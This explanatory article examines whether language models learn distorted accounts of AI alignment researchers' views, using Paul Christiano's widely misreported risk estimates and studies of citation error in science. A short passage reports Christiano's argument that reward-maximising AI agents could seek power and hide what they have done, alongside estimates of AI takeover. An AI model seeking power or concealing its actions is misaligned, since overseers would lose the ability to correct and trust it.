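# Do language models learn false accounts of what AI alignment researchers believe?

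## What does it mean for a model to misstate a researcher's position?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and of what happens if they do not. Alignment researchers disagree about a great deal, often in public, in papers, blog posts, podcasts and forum threads that journalists and other writers summarise with varying care. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from this kind of text. A person who asks a chatbot what a particular researcher thinks about AI risk may therefore get the researcher's actual view or a distorted version of it. No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots distort alignment researchers' views, so the case has to rest on evidence about other people and other kinds of fact.

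### What alignment researchers disagree about

One dispute is over the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field often state as a number and informally call their "p(doom)". Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives a median of 25% across 59 respondents, with answers from 5% to 95%, though commenters objected that the invitations had favoured one cluster of opinion. Estimates vary even more outside that group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the arguments that guests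 on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and less over values.

Researchers also differ on how hard the technical problem is, though the camps are closer than their reputations suggest. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) writes that he has never been more optimistic, because simple interventions have worked well on current models, but he also writes that aligning systems whose actions humans can no longer follow is an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), his colleague at the AI company Anthropic, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. He is still very worried, because he thinks the field has not yet met the hard part and the evidence so far does not rule out a problem on the scale of the Apollo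 programme. The two titles are nearly the same, so anyone who saw only the titles would take Leike for a pessimist.

On policy, "for a pause" and "against a pause" are poor labels for the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lifland (2026). Amodei holds that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that his company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland answers that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiation fails and the Chinese government seems set on racing, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

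### How a model comes to answer

A language model is a very large network whose behaviour depends on the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and clean a vast number of examples from across the internet. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over billions or trillions of examples. Most of what it can later produce about a named researcher presumably comes from this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples, often combined with rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Finally, they build it into a product, which may include web access or a database of recent facts. A chatbot can therefore answer from its weights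 alone, with no document to consult and usually no trace of which text a claim came from. It can also use retrieval, in which the surrounding software first fetches documents and the model composes its answer from them.

### The parts of a position

A position consists of a person, a question, a stance on that question, the conditions attached to the stance, the confidence behind it, and a date. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) use only figure, issue and opinion for a benchmark of American public figures. Those three parts are enough to record who supports or opposes what, but alignment researchers seldom express their views as simple support or opposition.

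Take an invented researcher, Ines Halvard. In March 2023 she writes that governments should pause the training of more powerful models, provided that the United States and China both sign up. She is about 60% sure that such a pause would do more good than harm. In 2025 she changes her mind and says so. A model can misstate each part of her 2023 position separately.

| Part | A report that gets it wrong | Distortion |
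|---|---|---|
| Person | "Halvard's co-author wants a joint pause" (he never said so) | Wrong owner |
| Question | "Halvard thinks AI will probably wipe us out" | Merged questions |
| Stance | "Halvard opposes a joint pause" (written in 2023) | Reversed stance |
| Conditions | "Halvard wants the United States to pause" | Dropped condition |
| Confidence | "Halvard is certain that a joint pause would help" | Inflated confidence |
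| Date | "Halvard favours a joint pause" (written in 2026) | Outdated view |

Merging different questions is probably the easiest mistake to make with real researchers, because people use p(doom) for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for eleven named people, from 99.9% for Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for LeCun, while noting that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. One respondent to the summit survey put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it. Two such people could give the same p(doom) and mean different events. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, had the same problem in 17 interviews with AI safety experts, who interpreted his questions somewhat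 differently and so often answered slightly different ones.

A model can also misstate a researcher's position by leaving out its conditions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, guesses that literal human extinction is around 25% likely *if* AI takes over. Without the "if", that becomes a forecast of extinction he did not make. He has also written that political will for international coordination, together with serious investment in safety work, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). The two figures concern different questions under different assumptions, so a model that gives only the numbers would make him seem to contradict himself.

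A researcher's confidence is harder to recover from the record. The group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning polled 14 researchers on an 11-point scale from disagreement to agreement. Its *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) acknowledges that a mark in the middle might express either a settled, middling view or uncertainty. A summary that called such a researcher "neutral" might therefore attribute an opinion the researcher doesn't hold.

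An account of someone's position can also be out of date. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A model whose training text ends in 2025 can contain only the old figure, so it would accurately describe a view he no longer holds. In Hubinger's post, both the date and the question matter. He lowered one of his estimates from 5–10% to 1–5%, but it covers only the chance that scaling up pretraining by itself produces catastrophic misalignment, one of three routes he considers. A writer who quoted 1–5% as Hubinger's p(doom) would be using the updated figure to answer the wrong question.

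Every summary leaves something out, so a short answer isn't necessarily a distortion. A reasonable test is whether the omission changes what a reader would expect the person to say about a case that matters. "Halvard favoured a joint pause in 2023" omits her 60% and does little harm, but "Halvard wanted America to pause" would mislead a reader about her view of a pause without China. Paraphrase also adds things. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which rested on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated and their software supplied. A fair summary often has to supply premises too, and there is no sharp line between filling in an argument and attributing to someone a claim they didn't make.

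### Believing something and its being true

"Halvard believes that a pause would help" and "a pause would help" are separate claims that need separate evidence. Her writings show whether she believes it, but whether she is right depends on what a pause would actually do. LeCun and Yampolskiy cannot both be right about the level of risk, yet a model could report both of their views accurately. A model could also give a sound assessment of AI risk but attribute it to a researcher who rejects it. So one can check a model's attributions without resolving the underlying dispute, which is likely to stay open for some time.

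Models may not always separate what someone believes from what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Suzgun and colleagues that models often fail to acknowledge a belief the user has just stated when the belief is false. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which small open models were given a text where Anna thinks a cup is one colour and it is actually another. The models then had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Given only "The cup is", they defaulted to the real colour. Both experiments tested beliefs stated in the prompt, which is quite different from recalling a researcher's views from training. Still, they make it plausible that a model may be less likely to report that a serious researcher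 holds a view if the model treats that view as false.

### Where a wrong answer comes from

Suppose a chatbot generates the false claim that Halvard wants the United States to pause alone. The model may have learned this from training text that contained the claim, perhaps many times. Two other mechanisms can produce the same error, but only this one bears directly on whether models learn false accounts of researchers from the web.

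The model may have made the answer up because its training text contained too little about her. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Three popular chatbots each gave a wrong title for his dissertation. The paper proves that pretraining would lead to errors even on an error-free corpus, by showing that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid ones from invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of questions a freshly pretrained model gets wrong should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training often fails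 to stop models from making up answers, because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

A position that a researcher has stated only once, in an obscure post, resembles a birthday. If a model gets it wrong, it more likely made up the answer than learned a distortion, since that requires someone prominent enough for others to have retold the view. Repeated errors are weaker evidence of a learned distortion for opinions than for birthdays. A learned error should come back in the same form, while made-up birthdays vary because there are 364 wrong answers. But a yes-or-no question about a pause has only one wrong answer, so made-up errors will match too. A model that guesses from a stereotype, such as that safety researchers generally want to stop AI, will also make the same mistake every time.

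The remaining possibility is that the model misreads a correct document. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered either two or three in each of ten trials, although the word was in the question and the correct answer is one. On longer material, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 35 models answering questions from documents and found that skill at finding facts in a text and resistance to inventing them can vary independently. Models in the Llama 3 family were good at finding facts but poor at resisting invention. The documents were general test material, so the result does not show how often models misread a researcher's essay, but it does mean that a model given the right essay may still misstate it. And if the retrieved document itself distorts the researcher's position, even a model that reads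 it carefully will pass the error on.

### What the claim needs

For models to teach people false accounts of alignment researchers in the way the worry supposes, three things have to hold together:

1. Distortions of researchers' positions are common in the text that models train on.
2. Training picks them up, in preference to accurate versions in the same text.
3. They survive fine-tuning and retrieval, and appear in the answers people get.

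Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Journalists might constantly misreport Halvard, but each in a different way, so that her own essay is the only version that recurs. Or the web might carry mostly one false version, which the model learns, while every chatbot people use looks up her essay before answering. The model would still have learned the error, and would repeat it whenever someone ran it without a search tool.

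## Have alignment researchers been misreported?

Journalists and other writers have misstated alignment researchers' views, though the error is often in the headline of an article that quotes the researcher correctly. Paul Christiano is an unusually good test case because he gave several spoken probabilities in 2023, news outlets picked different ones, and he also explained in writing what he meant. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its behaviour. He led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until 2021, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

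### Two numbers on a podcast

In April 2023 Christiano spent almost two hours on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. News outlets reported the percentages he gave for the likelihood of death by AI. The episode page, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), lists about two minutes on "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" and about half an hour on technical solutions.

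According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), the hosts had asked Christiano about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario". Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at "something like" 10–20%. He expected a slower transition than Yudkowsky does, lasting perhaps a year, from AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" to accelerating change. On that view, many troubles would feel like AI problems simply because they came very soon after AI. "Overall", he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

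The words "overall" and "more up to" suggest that the second number is a total, covering the takeover risk and whatever else might go wrong in a period of very fast change. A listener could follow this, but a headline usually has room for only one number.

Business Insider printed both figures in its article and put 50% in the headline. Tristan Bove (2023) put the takeover figure in the headline of his Fortune article, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. The article gives both figures, but it quotes the 50-50 remark first and leaves out the passage about the transition, so it is unclear what lower figure "more up to" rises from. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* omits the 10–20% figure and describes Christiano as seeing a significant chance of the "destruction of humanity". TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for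 humanity?* drew on Business Insider's report and also led with 50%. Noor Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the lower range. Even David Hoffman, the podcast's co-host, left out the 50-50 remark when he told subscribers, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, about a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI leading to catastrophe.

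Two of these outlets also exaggerated Christiano's role by calling him a "ChatGPT creator", which makes the forecast sound like an admission by the product's inventor. He left OpenAI in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, although his earlier work on training methods did contribute to it.

### What he meant

Christiano wrote a clarification because, as he explained in the comments below it, he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen some people misinterpret them. He distinguished dying from having a bad future, because AI systems might take control of the world without killing everyone. He also distinguished deaths that AI causes from deaths that follow soon after it, for example in a war fought with new technology. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

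| Outcome | His estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity's future irreversibly messed up within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% additional extinction, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

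The three estimates overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. Christiano also described them as very rough, asking readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures" and warning that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

With these figures it is possible to work out which question each headline came closest to answering.

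| Headline | Nearest written estimate | What someone who read only the headline would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider: 50% chance of "doom" | 46%, future messed up | Most people survive in many of these futures |
| Bove: 10–20% chance of takeover with many or most dead | 11%, most dead because of takeover | The further risk of a takeover that leaves most people alive |
| The Independent: 50% chance AI ends in "doom" | 46%, future messed up | The separate, lower figure for takeover, which the article omits too |
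| TechRadar: 50% chance of doom for humanity | 46%, future messed up | The lower figure, which the article does give |
| Al-Sibai: 20% chance of "apocalypse" | 20%, most dead from any cause | The lower end of his range, and the 50-50 remark |

The 50% headlines therefore have roughly the right number, but they attach it to a word that most readers will take to mean death. A reader of The Independent who concluded that Christiano saw a 50% chance of humanity's destruction would have a figure more than twice his estimate that most people die. The 20% headline matches one of Christiano's written figures, but only by luck. Al-Sibai took the number from a remark about takeover, while nearly half of Christiano's written 20% comes from other causes.

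Fortune's headline is the most faithful, but Christiano's own phrase, "AI takeover, many or most humans dead," combines two outcomes that he separates in writing, where he puts takeover at 22% and mass death at 11%. His spoken range of 10–20% includes the lower figure and stops just short of the higher one. A reporter could quote him exactly and still leave readers thinking that takeover and mass death are the same event.

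People who followed the debate closely had trouble too. One person who replied to the clarification put their own estimate of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, and had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. That is understandable, because a list of p(doom) figures that circulated a month before the podcast gave his as 10–20%, alongside single figures for other people ranging from 2% to over 90%. Newspaper readers and insiders could therefore hold quite different beliefs about his p(doom), each based on a real quotation.

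Christiano's clarification also contains a second 50%. His 15% for takeover by human-built systems takes into account the efforts people will make to prevent one. He wrote in a reply that if nobody made any effort, he would put it at more like 50%. That is a different claim from the 50-50 on the podcast, and an account that gave only "Christiano, 50%" could refer to either claim.

### How his position changed

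In 2023 Christiano did not expect very powerful AI soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano*, the page for a three-hour interview that year, summarised his "relatively modest timelines" as a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. ("Timelines" is the field's word for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.)

By September 2026, Christiano had become much more worried about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk that fast-improving AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A footnote puts this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He again cautioned that the numbers are subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that produces stable estimates.

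He thought companies could fully automate AI research within several months to several years. AI systems would then improve the methods that produce their successors, and six months of that might bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in nearly a decade. He also argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He took recent incidents as evidence that this worry is more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

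His estimates suggest that his concern about the next few years rose several-fold between 2023 and 2026. His 22% estimate for takeover in 2023 had no deadline, while his 15% estimate for loss of control in 2026 covered only three years, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that he had grown calmer. Multiplying the 22% by the 15% chance that the technology would exist by 2030 gives an earlier near-term risk of roughly 3%. This calculation is crude, since the two numbers multiplied may not assume quite the same kind of AI.

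By this point, Christiano had been linked to a 15% chance of four different events: that AI systems built by humans take over, that humanity ruins its future in some other way, that advanced AI arrives by 2030, and that humans lose control within three years. A model that answered "15%" when asked about his view of AI risk could be right or wrong depending on which probability the user meant, and the user might not have said.

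He also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He wrote that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

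A model whose training text stopped in 2025 would have no information about any of this. Without a search tool, it would probably describe Christiano as a former OpenAI researcher with modest timelines and give one of the 2023 percentages. It could even link him with Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, because Patel noted in late 2023 that Christiano sat on the trust that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board. A user who asked what Christiano thinks today would think he is far less alarmed than he is.

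### The same man in the 2026 headlines

Christiano's warnings in November 2026 drew another round of coverage, with some of the same problems. In a lecture in Toronto he said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs's (2026) headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, replaces most people in the room with "you". This matters because the most likely cause of death for a healthy student may be quite different from that of an eighty-year-old with heart disease. "Most likely" also doesn't mean "more likely than not". If a person's risk is spread over many diseases and accidents, the top one can be well under 50%. Gibbs opens the article with the full quotation, so anyone who read the first sentence would have the correct version.

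A week later, Patel interviewed him again and asked how likely he thought an AI takeover was in the next 6–12 months. He answered "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that significantly slowed them down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him correctly and explains that he was speaking as a private citizen, but its headline turns his comparison into an estimate and gives it the authority of his board seat.

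Whether "about 10%" is a distortion is debatable. Patel had asked for a number, and Christiano leaned towards 10%. Christiano also had reasons to change his estimate after September. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. But "more like 10% than 1%" fits a wide range of estimates. If he was thinking in ratios, as people often do with small risks, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so his September estimate of 4% would already qualify. If he was thinking in plain differences, the halfway point is 5.5%, so he must have raised his estimate. "About 10%" seems a fair headline but a poor entry in a table of his forecasts, because a later reader might conclude that his estimate had more than doubled in two months.

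Reports of what Christiano wants AI companies to do also dropped or changed his conditions. He told Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms right now if the improvements could easily spread or be stolen. Constantin's article keeps the reason, that the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. Its short description in search results has only "I think they should stop that right now" and the words "AI lab algorithm work". In Patel's summary, Christiano wants a pause until companies can secure their models and research secrets. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a pause until both security and alignment are ready. These versions lead to different predictions about what Christiano would say if a company fixed its security next year but made no progress on alignment.

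Mowshowitz also summarises the interview as a 50% chance of disaster if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can. If a later writer left out Mowshowitz's condition, Christiano would again be reported as giving AI a 50% chance of doom, on grounds that have little to do with what he said in 2023.

The accuracy of a label can be harder to judge than that of a number. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes Christiano's statement accurately, but its headline calls him a "doomer", a word Al-Sibai had used for Yudkowsky in 2023 to distinguish Christiano from him. The Toronto lecture arguably supports the newer headline, because Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. On the other hand, his estimate of a 15% chance of such a loss of control over three years leaves an 85% chance that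 it doesn't happen in that time, and he took the job because he thought the risk could be reduced. There is no agreed threshold for being a doomer, so the label can't be checked as a claim like "Christiano opposes a pause" could be. A test of whether models misreport him would have to leave out such labels or test what models infer from them.

### Other people, and thinner evidence

The record is less complete for other researchers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed a colleague who had resigned over the dangers of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that many people treated his post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Both readings concern his motives, and the marketing one assumes he didn't mean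 it when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. But he had set out similar worries at length in a post the year before. That earlier post also estimated the risk from one route to catastrophe at 1–5%, which readers could easily mistake for a contradiction of "over 10%".

The same Axios article lists Hubinger's figure alongside others. It reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's phrase could easily cover disasters that leave most people alive. Axios warns that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, but it still presents all the figures as agreeing with Hubinger's position. A reader might well remember Amodei as the one who thinks extinction most likely.

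TechRadar's article on Christiano contains two smaller errors about other people. Business Insider, its source, mentions that Yudkowsky "has been described as an 'AI doomer'", but TechRadar calls him a "well-known AI skeptic". An AI sceptic usually doubts that the technology will amount to much, whereas Yudkowsky fears that it will become powerful enough to kill everyone. TechRadar also describes the open letter of March 2023 as a call to pause the development of ChatGPT and other AI systems for at least six months. According to Bove, the letter called for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, and for developers to work on making existing models more reliable. Someone who signed it could have been happy for OpenAI to keep improving the existing ChatGPT.

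Some people complain of misreadings without showing both the original claim and the misreading. Liron Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, lists among his topics how people mischaracterise Yudkowsky's "airstrike" claim about data centres. The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes about AI but isn't an alignment researcher, published *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten after what he calls a minor spat over someone misinterpreting him. Neither complaint proves much on its own, because a person who dislikes an accurate summary may also call it a misreading. Still, Alexander's remedy of stating his views precisely is a good one. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Readers can then see what a summary such as "Alexander expects AGI in 2034" leaves out.

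These cases are hand-picked, and most concern one man who is unusually prominent and unusually willing to give numbers. They show that the kind of text models train on sometimes distorts researchers' positions, but they don't show how often, because accurate articles about alignment researchers attract no complaints and seldom end up in a collection like this. Estimating an error rate would require sampling reports without knowing in advance which were wrong, as researchers have done for scientific citations.

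### When the researcher's wording is part of the cause

Sometimes the people being reported on are mainly to blame for the misreporting. A commenter on the online version of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* complained that writers on AI risk tend to state only as much risk as they need to justify the action they recommend. As a result, the commenter said, readers never learn the actual estimate and fix on the lowest number in the range. One of the commenter's examples is the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Another is Christiano. According to the commenter, the original wording of his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent AI takeover was relatively low. If so, the press understated his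 fears in 2019 and overstated them four years later, and his own phrasing contributed both times.

Probabilities are also easy to misread. Axios observes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Christiano tried to convey that uncertainty with the phrase "0.5 significant figures", but the caveat is much less quotable than the number, and it was not in the remarks that newspapers quoted. To avoid a false headline, a researcher could say "somewhere between unlikely and a coin toss", though that would invite complaints of vagueness.

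Another disadvantage of speech is that software often transcribes it. Patel's page for the 2023 interview has an automatically generated transcript, with a warning that it may contain errors. In one passage, Christiano objects to technology companies that would "build a new species of mines" and try to make money from it, where he presumably said "minds". A human reader will correct this without noticing, and a language model probably would too. A missing "not" or a mistranscribed percentage would be harder to catch, and a transcript is often the closest thing online to a primary source for what a researcher said aloud.

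## How do claims change as they are cited and retold?

Since the 1980s, researchers have checked samples of scientific citations against their sources, and in medicine about one in six is wrong in some way. A citation resembles a news report of a researcher's view, because one writer restates what another has written and names the source, but it is easier to check because the source is a fixed text. Nobody appears to have sampled reports about alignment researchers in this way, so the best measurements of how claims change in retelling come from medicine, psychology and other sciences.

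### How often citations are wrong

In these studies, a quotation error is a reference that doesn't support the statement it accompanies, not a misspelt name or a wrong page number. An error is major if the source gives the claim no support at all, and minor if the main point survives. An early study by De Lacey and colleagues found both kinds. Some authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Others wrote "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

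Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references were wrong and 11.9% had major errors. Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% had major errors.

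The fall in the error rate is mostly due to a change of method. Medical papers cite each reference about 1.6 times on average, but many of the studies counted each reference only once. If checkers find 20 errors among 100 references, the rate looks like 20%. But those references support about 156 statements, so only about 13% of the statements are wrong. When Baethge and Jergas applied this correction to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%, almost the same as their new total. They found no improvement in accuracy over the four decades.

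Error rates vary widely between studies. The 28 early studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%, and the 2025 analysis implies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation must come from differences in judgement, because in one study two checkers agreed poorly about which quotations contained minor errors. Many studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that the review took from another source, even when the finding is correct.

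Studies in other fields report broadly similar figures. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that Cobb and colleagues checked 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals and found that about 19% either left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source. *MyCites* reports that, in a sample of 306 ecology citations, 7.2% had no support in the source and 11.1% cited a source that was open to other readings, sometimes including the opposite one. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* estimates that, in prominent general science journals, about a quarter of cited articles don't completely support the statement they are cited for. These figures shouldn't be ranked against each other, because "wrong", "lacking nuance" and "not completely supported" are different standards.

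### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the records of almost 40,000 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics, and found that addiction was rare among recipients with no history of it. The patients were in hospital for brief stays, and the letter had no data on people who take opioids at home for months.

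Other publications had cited the letter 608 times by the end of March 2017. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% of these citations used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin came on the market. The researchers who counted the citations believe that the pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors who prescribed the drugs, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. That is plausible, but counting citations can't show what doctors would have prescribed without them.

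The title of Porter and Jick's letter, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", also omits that the patients were in hospital. Someone who had read only the title would make the same mistake as most of the people who cited the letter. Similarly, someone who read only the 2023 headlines about Paul Christiano would have a number without knowing what it was the probability of. Many of the citing sentences were probably close to the letter's own words, but they misled because a doctor treating back pain would assume that the finding applied to patients with back pain.

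Hundreds of authors also made the same error of dropping one condition, which made the letter look like support for one false belief. If each had misreported the letter differently, no single wrong version would have stood out.

### From hypothesis to fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a single claim through the whole literature on it. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

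Ten of the papers contained data directly relevant to the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which studied 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The laboratory that published them had also published two of the neglected papers, so authors seem to have been avoiding the unwelcome results rather than the people who produced them.

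Review articles then multiplied the effect. Greenberg counted every chain of citations and found 220,553 that supported the claim, against 28 for the critical view. Four reviews by the same group, none containing new data, were part of 95% of all the chains. A reader who looked up the references would have found many papers that agreed with the claim, based on very few experiments.

Claims also became more certain as they were cited. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Greenberg named several of these distortions, and most of them could also occur in reports of a person's opinion. The table applies them to Ines Halvard, the invented researcher who favoured a joint American and Chinese pause in 2023 and later changed her mind.

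| Distortion | In the myositis papers | In articles about Halvard |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors ignore the six critical papers | Writers quote her 2023 essay and ignore her change of mind |
| Amplification | Reviews with no new data cite one another | Articles about her cite other articles about her |
| Citation diversion | Authors cite a study as confirmation, though three of its five patients had none of the protein | A campaigner cites her essay as support for an American pause |
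| Citation transmutation | "May represent" becomes "precedes" | "60% sure" becomes "has shown" |
| Dead-end citation | The cited paper has nothing on which change comes first | The linked interview never mentions a pause |

Greenberg chose a claim from his own specialty, so we can't tell from his network how common the pattern is, and he didn't test whether the claim was true. When he simulated a network in which authors who cited the supportive papers also cited the equivalent critical ones, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. Selective citing was therefore enough to produce most of the apparent consensus.

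Later studies found similar patterns in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examined 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs. The studies mostly cited one another, and only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two popular beliefs about food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and measured how many citation chains ended in a document that gave no source or didn't make the claim.

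### Credit for a recommendation nobody made

The most relevant case for alignment researchers concerns a formula that two psychologists are famous for recommending, although they never did. The inverse efficiency score combines how fast people answer with how often they are right. It divides the average response time by the proportion of correct answers, so someone who takes 600 milliseconds and gets 80% right scores 750. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, found 19 papers from 2023 alone that credited the score to a 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby that doesn't contain the formula.

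The score, a ratio that combines speed and accuracy, appears in a book that Townsend and Ashby published in 1983. They needed to combine the two measures to make a theoretical point, and they adopted the ratio "for illustrative purposes", describing their measure of accuracy as a compromise. The first experimenters to use the ratio wrote that Townsend and Ashby "suggest" it. Christie's master's thesis and a published article then both referred to their "recommendation", and later authors called the score a standard way to combine the two measures. Each change was small, and an ambiguous phrase in the book ("the ratio of the two") made the misreading easier. Christie, who also named the score, is one of the three people who traced the error. Their simulations suggest that the score is bad at correcting for people who trade accuracy for speed, which is what most people use it for.

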